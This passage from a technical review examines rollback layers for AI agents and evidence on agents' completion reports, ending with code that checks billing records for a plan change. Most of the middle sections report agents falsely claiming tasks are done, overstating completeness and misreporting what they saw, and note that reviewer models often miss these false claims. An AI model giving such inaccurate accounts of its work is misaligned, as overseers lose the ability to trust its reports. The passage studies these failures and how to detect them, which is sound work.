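| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

These results support the complaint that SagaLLM uses too much computation. When something unexpected breaks its plan, SagaLLM makes a new one, and each new plan can lead to more cancellations. In an extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, it used 5 million tokens over ten rounds of planning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before abandoning the task.

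The results don't show that prompts pick the wrong compensation, which was the original objection, and there is no clear sign that using prompts made RAC less reliable. By default, RAC also used prompts to find compensations in these tests. The researchers also tested a version with compensations entered by hand on seven of the eight planning problems, and both versions succeeded in every run in the main results. In a later table, the version with prompts succeeded in only one run of three on one of those problems, and the difference isn't explained.

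The flight problem is the most relevant to half-finished changes, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that worked. RAC did best on it with Gemini. But when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to say much, but they don't establish that RAC's rollback is dependable. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code didn't work. Perera and colleagues wrote to the SagaLLM team, got no reply and repaired the code themselves.

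### Holding effects back until the end

SagaLLM and RAC let each step take effect immediately and try to undo it later, which doesn't work for steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays effects where it can. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies which records a call reads or changes and the kind of effect it has.

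| Kind of effect | When the tool runs | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Possible to delay, such as writing a local file | At the end | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At the end | Atomix never runs the tool |

In the plan change, Atomix would open plan B and assign its seats immediately but hold the welcome email until the end. If the company can't restore plan A after cancelling it, Atomix would hold the cancellation until the end too. A well-designed saga would use the same order, and Atomix gets it from the labels on the tools.

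When every call has returned, the software that runs the agent seals the transaction, after which nothing can join it. Atomix then checks that earlier work on the same records has finished. Each transaction has a number, e, that gives its place in the order. For each record r, frontier(r) marks how far the earlier work on that record is complete. The transaction can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e for every record r that it read or changed.

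Suppose the plan change is number 12, and another agent is still adding five seats to plan A as number 11. The frontier for the seat record can't reach 12 until number 11 finishes, so the plan change waits.

Atomix also checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. It gives each record a version number that goes up with every committed change. If the agent counted 20 seats at version 7 and the record is now at version 8, Atomix aborts the plan change and tries again with the new count. But Atomix tracks only the calls that pass through its adapters, so if a manager added the seats on the vendor's website, the version number wouldn't change.

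A job with two irreversible effects is still a problem. Atomix has to release them one after the other, and if the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, it can only stop and record which one took effect. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software at this level can do better unless the vendors' systems support a joint commit.

The recovery test ran GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with tool calls made to fail at random. A run counted as clean only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or leftovers.

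| Recovery method | Clean runs, no added faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga with compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No transaction layer | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Atomix did far better than compensation alone, but it was statistically tied with restoring a checkpoint. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs of each method and 10% of calls failing, Atomix scored 58.8% and checkpoint restoration scored 53.5%, which is also a statistical tie. The researchers wrote their own small versions of the competing methods, so the saga row does not show how SagaLLM itself performs.

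Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is clearer with emails. The researchers set up 500 cases in which the job failed and the email should not have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails, checkpoint replay sent 200 and the saga sent 400. In 500 matching cases where the job succeeded, every method delivered all the emails. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but each needed more code per tool. Atomix's results depend on correct labels, and it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool.

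Another test had four agents compete over two orders, with faults and confirmation emails added. At the higher fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean. Three other methods got 62% or 63%, which is another tie, and checkpoint replay fell to 25%.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back even more of the agent's work. Changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. At the end, Cordon validates the whole job. If it passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

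Validation covers the whole job because steps that look harmless separately can be harmful together. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs and the message from the summary, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word.

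To handle crashes, Cordon records what it is about to do before it commits. If it crashes after sending a message from the outbox, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review.

Delaying everything would be awkward in a billing system, because it can't issue the identifier that the seat assignment needs while the request to open B is waiting in the outbox. Atomix avoids this by running reversible calls immediately. Cordon is probably better suited to files and messages than to billing calls that depend on one another.

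Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred every time. The existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because each workflow apparently had only one type of existing defence, whereas a company might use several, and the researchers built the workflows around the risks that Cordon was designed to catch.

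The rollback test is more convincing, though it covers only local files. The researchers scripted five failures and ran each three times. The agent's work could continue in all 15 runs after Cordon's rollback. After a rollback with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, work could continue in none of the runs with the simpler commands and in 12 with a fuller clean-up.

Cordon didn't make the agent worse at ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench tasks, and 100% both with and without it on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On the risky workflows, Cordon increased the average job time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request.

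### Making the commit depend on the task

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, build the task into the definition of a transaction. They define an agentic transaction as a sequence of steps

τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the information the model has at step i, aᵢ is the action it takes and fᵢ is the feedback it gets. The transaction commits only if it "satisfies the required task conditions and preserves all semantic invariants". Otherwise, the software has to undo or compensate for what the agent has done. In the plan change, one task condition would be that plan A is no longer active. An invariant might be that a customer has at most one active plan when a transaction ends.

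The paper's system, ACID-Agent, is much narrower than this definition. It answers questions by analysing data files. In each cycle, it explores the data, runs code and validates the result. It keeps the result only if validation passes. Otherwise it discards the attempt without passing it to later steps, and retries up to two times.

Validation looks for errors in the code, asks a language model to review the work and measures whether the evidence supports the code. For the last of these, a small model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in a piece of the code. For a piece with n tokens whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ,

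confidence = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The software calculates it twice, once with the notes from the exploration and once without them. Suppose the code keeps only the rows from 2019. If the notes barely raise the model's confidence in that filter, the agent may have guessed it, so the software sends the agent back to try again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both using Qwen3.5-397B. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller (77.4% against 74.2%), and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, ACID-Agent scored 90.0%, but only 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its workspace and memory, which is useful evidence for keeping failed work away from later steps. However, the tasks produce answers rather than changes to business records,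 so they don't test whether the system can undo a booking or a subscription.

### When no call fails

Suppose the agent opens plan B, assigns the seats, posts the credit and finishes. Every call succeeds, but plan A is still active. The mechanisms in the five papers imply the following.

| System | What triggers an undo or blocks the commit | Would it detect that A is still active? |
|---|---|---|
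| SagaLLM | A failed step, or a rejection by a validation agent | Only if a validation agent has the rule and applies it |
| RAC | A failed call, or an optional prompt written by the user | Not by default |
| Atomix | A failed call, a conflict with other work, or an optional check written by the user | Not by default |
| Cordon | An effect that breaks a rule | Not by default |
| Agentic Transaction, as defined | An unmet task condition | Yes, if somebody has stated the condition |
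| ACID-Agent, as built | A code error, weak evidence or a critical review | Only if the reviewing model notices |

RAC has no failed call to react to here. In the published algorithm, its optional scan for unreported errors runs after each successful call, which is too early for this case. Both plans are supposed to be active just after the agent opens B, so a prompt that looked for two active plans would cancel B before the agent could cancel A. To be useful here, the scan would have to wait until the agent had finished.

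SagaLLM also starts compensations in response to a failure, but if the model's plan never included cancelling A, there is no cancellation step to fail. The user who approves the plan or a validation agent might notice the omission. Chang and Geng require a completed saga to preserve the system's invariants, but somebody has to supply the rule about two plans, and a language model has to apply it correctly.

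Atomix would commit the three changes and send the welcome email. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the user to check whether the result makes sense, and they let the user run such a check just before the commit. The check receives a list of the records that the transaction read and changed. If the agent looked at plan A, the check can find an active plan that the transaction read but didn't cancel. If the agent never looked at plan A, it isn't on the list, and the check has to query the billing system.

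Cordon does validate the whole job, so it might seem certain to catch the problem. But its nine rules cover matters such as secrets, authority, approvals and whether the software can undo a change. One of them has the promising name "boundary completeness", but it requires only that Cordon record every action that has side effects. It doesn't require the agent to take every action that the job needs. The paper's definition of a violation has the same limit:

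∃ s, t: commit(s, t) ∧ ¬Allowed(s, Cₜ)

A violation occurs when some effect s becomes final at time t although the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at that time (together, Cₜ) don't allow it. A cancellation that never happened isn't an effect, so it can't be a violation. A company could get around this with a policy that forbids opening B unless the same transaction cancels A, which would make opening B without cancelling A a violation.

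Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction*, the plan change can't commit while plan A is active, but ACID-Agent doesn't fully implement that definition. Its confidence measure scores code that the agent wrote, so it can't detect a missing cancellation. Only the reviewing model could catch the omission, and it might miss it.

None of the five evaluations measured skipped removals, but the runs without added faults give a rough idea of how much a transaction layer helps with the agent's own mistakes. In those runs, the agent completed 6 of 10 τ-bench tasks with Atomix and 5 with no transaction layer. Cordon's gain of 2.5 points on τ-bench was also within the normal variation between runs. The samples are small and the failures probably include many kinds of mistake, but the results fit what the mechanisms would predict, which is that the layers help a lot when tools fail and not much when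 the agent leaves something out.

Even a system that detects the problem may respond badly. If a check in Atomix rejects the plan change, Atomix aborts it and cancels B, which puts the customer back on plan A even though the agent needed only one more call to finish. It would be better to run the check before sealing the transaction, tell the agent that A is still active and let it make the missing call. ACID-Agent comes closer by passing the result of a failed validation back to the agent, but it also discards the attempt.

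### How rare rollback is

All five systems are research software. Atomix, for example, is about 2,000 lines of Python that run in a single process. Companies can already buy workflow engines such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions, which retry failed steps and can resume a job after a crash. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these products don't hold back outside effects until conflicting work has finished.

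Research on rollback for agents is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, about 6%, had any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on that information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The survey also found 200 works that deal with writing information and only 66 that deal with forgetting it.

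Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so the true share may be lower than 6%. They describe their counts as estimates, not a census. The survey is mainly about what agents remember, not billing or access systems, and it counts publications, so it can't show how many companies can undo an agent's work.

Ordinary permission software doesn't prevent half-finished changes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that such software evaluates one request at a time and can only allow or deny it. The proposed design adds six other responses: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, deferring it and rolling back. It can also check whether the agent's whole plan is permitted before the first action. But a plan that opens B and never cancels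 A may contain only permitted actions.

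## Why the agent's own report is not evidence of completion

Most of the transaction systems above commit once the agent has finished, so they rely on the agent to know when its work is done. Agents often get this wrong. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) tested agents on office jobs that span 47 simulated business applications, including email, calendars and customer records. Both work for Zapier, which connects such applications. A program checks the records at the end of each job and ignores the agent's closing message.

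Some of the checks test whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. In a task described on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. Three checks test whether the agent marked the correct deal and sent two emails. The other three test that it did not notify three other teams, so an agent can't pass by emailing everybody.

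When a model failed, it usually reported success anyway. This happened in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Such a report is a false completion, a claim that the task is done when the required postconditions don't hold.

At launch in April, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of the tasks. If it reported success on every task it passed and on 72% of those it failed, it would have reported success on about 75 of every 100 tasks, and about 10 of those reports would have been correct.

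Shepard and Salimans also found that models often handled only part of a list, such as 12 emails or 8 sales leads, and then summarised the job as if they had finished it. They don't give a figure for how often this happened. An agent that only opens plan B and assigns the seats, then reports that the switch is complete, makes the same mistake with a shorter list of tasks.

These tasks were deliberately hard, with policies buried in emails and outdated rows in spreadsheets. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku, a small model, scored 97%. A plan change with instructions that spell out the cancellation would probably go wrong much less often than the main tasks did.

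### Scores since launch

Scores have risen quickly. By December 2026, the best result in each business area on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% in human resources (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 68% in marketing and operations (Gemini 4 Neon, tied with Gemini 4 Carbon in operations). A model that matched the leader in every area would pass about 58% of the tasks, so no single model has passed more than that overall. Zapier has also revised the benchmark since April, which could account for part of the rise.

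Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses Zapier's private tasks but gives much higher scores, with Gemini 4 Neon first at 79.3%, because it scores the tasks differently. Zapier passes a task only if every check passes. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. A model's score is the share of objectives it completes without breaking any guardrails.

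Under that definition, cancelling plan A is an objective, because A is active at the start. The plan change would have five objectives and one guardrail, that the contact details stay unchanged. An agent that never cancelled A would meet three of the five objectives and would not break the guardrail, so it would score 60% under Artificial Analysis' rule and zero under Zapier's.

Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of the objectives, but it scores no higher than 68% in any area under Zapier's rule. The newest models therefore do nearly everything a job requires but still get something wrong in about a third of jobs or more.

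Zapier's page still quotes the April figures for false completions, so the rates for newer models are unclear. A success report becomes more reliable as pass rates rise, even if the agent gets no better at judging its own work. Suppose an agent passes 58 tasks in 100 and reports success on all of those, but also on 72% of its failures. About 30 of its 88 success reports, or roughly a third, would be false.

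### How much "done" tells a reader

An agent's report of "done" is evidence of completion only if agents say it more often on runs they pass than on runs they fail. Toloka compared the two rates for the business tasks described earlier. For 16 of the 18 models, de la Gueronniere found that the rates differed by less than five percentage points, and neither was consistently higher.

GPT models claimed success on about 12% of their failed runs, while models from most other companies did so on 28% to 45%. But GPT models also seldom said "done" on the runs they passed, so their lower false-claim rate does not by itself show that they are more honest. The table illustrates this with three invented agents that each pass 100 runs and fail 100.

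| Agent | Says "done" on passed runs | Says "done" on failed runs | Share of "done" reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Talkative | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Informative | 90 | 12 | 88% |

The quiet agent and the informative agent make equally few false claims, but only the informative agent's "done" helps a reader judge whether a run passed. Half of all runs by the other two agents passed, and the runs they reported as "done" were no more likely to have passed than the rest.

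Models took about as many turns on the tasks they failed as on those they passed, so the length of a run did not indicate failure either.

An agent's admission of failure may be more useful than its claim of completion. Claude models gave up or asked for a human in 6% to 8% of their failures, and GPT models in 1% or less. When a Claude model did so, on average only about 8% of the other models could reliably do the task. A company should take such a message seriously, but it can't treat the lack of one as evidence that the task was completed.

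Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. False completions made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome. But the evidence comes from telecoms alone, which had 15 false completions, and telecoms tasks also differ from the others in many other ways.

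Advani also looked at older models on personal-app tasks in which the agent records its own result as "success" or "fail". In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, the agent had recorded "success". Agents in these runs typically read many records, changed none and then reported that they had finished.

A second model that reads the transcript may not detect that the work is unfinished. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service runs had succeeded, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple program based on word patterns did better. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of false completions, compared with 13% for the best model. However, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse in a business area it hadn't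 been trained on.

### What final reports get wrong in software work

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined agents' final reports. Both concern software work, so their percentages may not apply to billing or access changes.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and decides when a run ends). The researchers reviewed all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in one harness, openJiuwen. In 35 of these tasks, the agent ended with a final report, and each time it said that it had verified every requirement.

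In three of the 35 reports, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, for example as a fault in its own test, and the grader later failed the work on those points. The other 32 reports are more worrying for a reader, because the agent's own checks had apparently found nothing wrong. This harness asks the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes, which may partly explain why the reports sounded so alike.

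*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Some of the errors were small, such as a wrong count of files, so the share of reports that hid unfinished work is probably lower.

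The researchers sorted 339 other claims by type of error. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong. The examples in the table apply these categories to the plan change.

| Category | Claims (of 339) | What it might look like in a plan change |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | "The switch is complete" when plan A is still active |
| Misreported observations | 45 | "I assigned 20 seats" when the response showed 18 |
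| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | "Plan A ends automatically" when no such rule exists |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | "Plan A is cancelled", based on another customer's record |

The largest of the 11 subtypes, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, in which the agent says it has covered everything but has missed a required part. A few claims belong to more than one category. The counts favour errors that users notice, so they would not include a leftover plan that nobody spotted.

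An agent that falsely reports completion has often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived. The user found out only by looking at the original request, which still showed conflicts.

A report can also mislead by omission, as when the agent says that the customer is now on plan B but leaves out the steps it didn't finish. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, but it would not flag this report, because the claim in it is true.

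### Describing a change and making it

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a grader accepts a description of a change instead of the change itself. They gave agents 40 tasks in real applications, including a calendar, email and reminders, then rewrote the tasks so that the agents only had to produce text simulating the updates.

| Model | Score with real record changes | Score with simulated text |
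|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.78 | 66.71 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.74 | 64.57 |

Both models scored higher when they answered in text and didn't have to change any records. Most of the gap came from 7 of the 80 pairs of runs, in which the real version failed to execute properly and the text version scored 77 points higher on average. In another 13 pairs, the agent ran normally, but the real records scored an average of 14 points lower than its text description.

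The comparison covers two models with one main run per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It also doesn't measure false reports, because the text version asks for a description. But it shows that an agent can describe what the records should contain and still fail to enter it. Across the 11 models in the main test, 95.4% of failed runs had a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to a real application.

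### Three causes of a false report

An agent might wrongly report that the switch to plan B is complete because it never looked at plan A, because it misread what it saw, or because it misunderstands what "complete" requires. A reviewer can often tell from the trace which of these happened, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | What the trace shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the records | No call returned plan A's record | Require a lookup of all the customer's plans |
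| Misreading the records | A call returned "cancellation requested", and the agent reported "cancelled" | Have ordinary code compare the status with the required value |
| Wrong idea of "done" | A call returned "active", and the agent saw no problem | Give the agent the list of required conditions |

Agents in *AutomationBench* often failed to read the right records. They gave up when their first search found nothing, or assumed that information was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Requiring a lookup would help if it covered the right systems.

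Yang and colleagues describe an agent that misread a health check. It reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" after the check passed, but the check had tested the older version, which was still running.

An agent can be wrong about what counts as "done", as one task in Toloka's data shows. A guest had rented a property advertised with three bedrooms that had only two, and GPT-5.5 had to record a refund. It refunded the correct $313 in all five runs, but in two of them it classified the full refund as partial. Looking up the policy is not always enough to prevent such errors. Runs that consulted the policy had a pass rate about nine percentage points higher, but when they failed, 62% of the wrong fields were still ones that depended on applying a policy.

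An agent that falsely reports success may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report as a default way to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents that navigate and handle objects, leaves both possibilities open. De la Gueronniere concludes that agents have no working idea of what "done" means for a task, but the data doesn't establish this, because a model that ended most runs the same way could produce the same pattern. In Advani's personal-app data, two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. If the closing message is only a default, improving the agent's understanding won't make it reliable.

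### Asking the agent to check again

Most agents already check their work, so simply asking an agent whether it has really finished may add little. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution and graded that solution, then compared the agent's own check with the grade.

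The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. They repaired about half of the errors they detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of their wrong solutions overall. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong.

Self-checking is still worthwhile, since the work agents did after their first complete solution raised their success rate by an average of 25 points. But a company should treat an agent's report that it found a problem as strong evidence, and a report that it found none as weak evidence.

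Asking an agent to recheck its work before finishing has mixed effects on accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of prompting or organising checks, with seven models. Asking for a recheck raised average accuracy by 4.1 points on one set of software tasks and lowered it by 0.3 on another. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 15.5 points to a loss of 6.9.

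Whether asking the agent to check again helps probably depends on why it made the mistake. An agent that never looked at plan A may look when asked, and then cancel it. An agent that misread a status may read it correctly the second time. But an agent with the wrong idea of "done" will tend to apply the same wrong test again.

In a task from Li and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 had to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It wrote its own test, which compared frame 40 of the console's output with frame 60 of a model it had also built, and found no difference. When the harness prompted it to recheck, it spent seven more turns using the same test and again reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

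Rechecking can also do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent responded to the request by running live deployment tests and left the test content in place, so it failed a task it had passed without the request. A billing agent might similarly test a plan change by creating a charge on the customer's account and then leave it there.

A more specific question should work better than "Are you sure?" For the plan change, someone could ask, "Which plans does this customer have now, and which of them should be active?" The first half makes the agent check the records, and the second makes it say what it considers a finished change, which a person can compare with the company's policy.

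In the same study, a separate reviewer did better than self-checking. The reviewer was a second model, cheaper than most of the models it reviewed. It started afresh, examined the work and sent its findings back for repair. In two of the four versions tested, it also received a record of the agent's steps. Average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on the first set of tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on the second. Review added at most 25% to the original cost. In one run, the agent had written a search pattern that worked only if the date came after the network address. The agent's tests all used that order, but the reviewer tried the opposite order and found the error.

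Those reviewers had detailed task descriptions. A reviewer who receives only "Move her to plan B" could miss the cancellation just as the agent did.

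## Checking the records before the agent may report success

An ordinary program can check whether a plan change is complete by reading the billing records directly, rather than relying on the agent's report. The list of required changes already sets out what the finished records should look like, so the program can compare each line of the list with the records and return any lines that don't match.

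### A check for the plan change

The program below uses two sets of records. `before` is a copy it saved before the agent started, and `after` reads the current records. The program returns a list of unmet conditions, so an empty list means the change is complete. For brevity, it leaves out the charge scheduled for 15 March and the pending request for more seats.

```
def unmet_conditions(before, after, customer):
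    unmet = []
    open_plans = [s for s in after.subscriptions(customer)
                  if s.status != "cancelled"]
    new_plan = [s for s in open_plans
                if s.plan == "B" and s.status == "active"]

    # Must be present
    if len(new_plan) != 1:
        unmet.append("There must be exactly one active plan B")
    if after.seats(customer, "B") != 20:
        unmet.append("Plan B must have 20 seats")
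    if after.credits(customer) - before.credits(customer) != 200:
        unmet.append("There must be a new credit of $200")

    # Must be absent
    for s in open_plans:
        if s not in new_plan:
            unmet.append(f"Plan {s.plan} is still {s.status}")
    if after.seats(customer, "A") != 0:
        unmet.append("Plan A still has seats")

    # Must be unchanged
    if after.contact(customer) != before.contact(customer):
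        unmet.append("The contact details have changed")
    for invoice in before.invoices(customer):
        if invoice not in after.invoices(customer):
            unmet.append("An issued invoice is missing or altered")

    return unmet
```

Here is what it returns in three cases.

| Case | The records | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | B is active with 20 seats, A is cancelled with no seats, and the credit is there | An empty list |
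| Half-finished | B and the credit are there, but A is still active with 20 seats | "Plan A is still active" and "Plan A still has seats" |
| Over-deleted | As in the finished case, but the agent also deleted the paid February invoice for A | "An issued invoice is missing or altered" |

A program that checks only the first group of conditions would pass all three cases. Adding the absence conditions catches the half-finished case, but the over-deleted case still passes, because an agent that deletes everything connected with A also deletes every record of the old plan.

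### Searching every subscription

An agent that forgot about plan A may have changed only the new subscription for B. If the program reread only the records the agent had changed, it would find B active with 20 seats and pass the run.

One record is enough to prove that B exists, but no single record can prove that every old plan has gone. If Subs(c) stands for all of customer c's subscriptions, the two kinds of condition are

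Present: ∃ s ∈ Subs(c) such that s is an active plan B

Absent: ∀ s ∈ Subs(c), s is either cancelled or the new plan B

where ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". The program can stop looking for B once it finds it, but it has to go through the whole list to establish that nothing else is open.

The search can easily be too narrow. A search for subscriptions marked "active" misses any marked "past due", which may still produce charges, so the code above excludes only cancelled subscriptions. A search for plan A by name misses any other old plan the customer has. If the billing system returns long lists one page at a time, the program has to fetch every page.

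An absence condition can also pass because the search failed. If somebody mistypes the customer's identifier, the program may find no subscriptions, and therefore no old ones. In a plan change, the program would catch the mistake because it wouldn't find plan B either. A plain cancellation has no new plan to look for, so the check should pass only if the program finds plan A's record marked as cancelled.

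The search can also be too broad. If the customer pays for extra storage through a separate subscription, the code above would report it as an old plan. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, a 2026 benchmark of postconditions written by language models, calls a condition too strong if it rejects correct results and too weak if it accepts wrong ones. A condition that is too strong can do damage here, even though the paper notes that people often consider weak ones more dangerous. An agent that receives the message "Plan Storage is still active" may cancel the storage. The search should therefore cover every subscription but report only the kinds of plan that B replaces.

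### Comparing everything before and after

The code above protects only the records it names, which are the contact details and the invoices. Agent-Diff, the office-software benchmark from February 2026, instead counts every unlisted change as an error.

Pysklo and colleagues have their software copy every database table before the agent starts and again when it finishes. It then sorts the differences into three groups:

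- added records, which exist only in the second copy
- deleted records, which exist only in the first
- updated records, which have the same identifier in both but different contents

Each task comes with a contract that lists the required differences. Each line gives the type of difference, the table, the values that the record must have and the number of matching records. In one Box task, the user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent must delete the misfiled copy and tag the other one "Latin_America". The contract has one line for the deletion and one for the update.

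If ΔS is the set of all differences, A the contract and F the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last edit, a run is clean only if

ΔS \ cover(A, F) = ∅

A run is clean if the contract or the ignored fields account for every difference the software finds. A run passes if it is clean and satisfies every line of the contract. One unexpected change reduces the score to zero, even if the agent did eight of ten required things correctly.

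A contract for the plan change might look like this.

| Type | Record | Required values | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Subscription | Plan B, active | 1 |
| Updated | Subscription | Plan A, now cancelled | 1 |
| Added | Seat | On plan B | 20 |
| Deleted | Seat | On plan A | 20 |
| Added | Bill | Plan B, $300 | 1 |
| Deleted | Scheduled charge | Plan A, 15 March | 1 |
| Added | Credit | $200 | 1 |

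If the agent never cancels A, the second line fails because it requires one matching record and there are none. If the agent deletes the February invoice, the comparison shows a deletion that isn't in the contract. The contact details don't need their own line, because the comparison would also show any change to them as unlisted.

The contract's author can still forget to list the cancellation. The check then passes an agent that leaves A active and fails one that correctly cancels it, because the cancellation is an unlisted change. But this error is easy to find, because the first correct plan change fails the check and somebody has to ask why.

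The nine models in the benchmark varied widely. Without documentation for the software, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1 out of 100 and passed 76% of runs, while Llama 4 Scout scored 38.0 and passed 29%. Supplying the relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 percentage points. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a "hub", a fairly new feature of Box. Without documentation, it tried an unrelated feature, got empty responses and reported success anyway, but it completed the task once it had the documentation. The benchmark's method is more useful here than its rankings, because all nine models are now well behind the best and the published scores don't separate deletions from other changes.

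This comparison would be harder to run in a company than in a benchmark. In the test environment, only the agent changes anything, but in a real billing system an employee might correct the customer's phone number while the agent is changing the plan. The check would then reject a correct run. Limiting the comparison to one customer's records makes this less likely, and an audit log may show who made each change. The company also can't copy a vendor's whole database, only the records the vendor lets it read.

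*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, uses a narrower comparison. It lists the fields that must stay the same, and a separate model checks their values in fresh screenshots. This avoids false alarms from unrelated edits but misses damage to any field not on the list.

### Checking before trying again

A check can also run partway through a job, when the agent doesn't know whether a call worked. Mansoor and colleagues designed their protective layer for this situation. It handles each call as follows:

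1. The layer sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response clearly reports success or failure, the layer accepts it.
3. If the response is ambiguous, as with a timeout, the layer waits and then runs a read-only check.
4. The check returns true, false or unknown. "True" means that the change has taken effect, so the layer reports success. "False" means that it hasn't, so the layer sends the request again with the same key. "Unknown" means that the records don't settle the matter, so the layer waits and checks again.

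The layer stops after a fixed number of attempts. A third result besides true and false matters because systems can be slow to show a change. If the request to cancel A times out and the billing system is briefly unreadable, a program limited to true or false would have to return one without evidence for either.

The layer computes the key from four things:

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

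A hash function turns these inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. If the billing system supports such keys, it carries out only one request for each. But if the agent itself repeats a request after the time period has rolled over, the repeat gets a new key and the system carries it out again. And if a customer is due two identical credits in the same period, both would have the same key, so the system would not issue the second. A key based on the job and the step, such as "plan change 12, cancel A", would avoid both problems.

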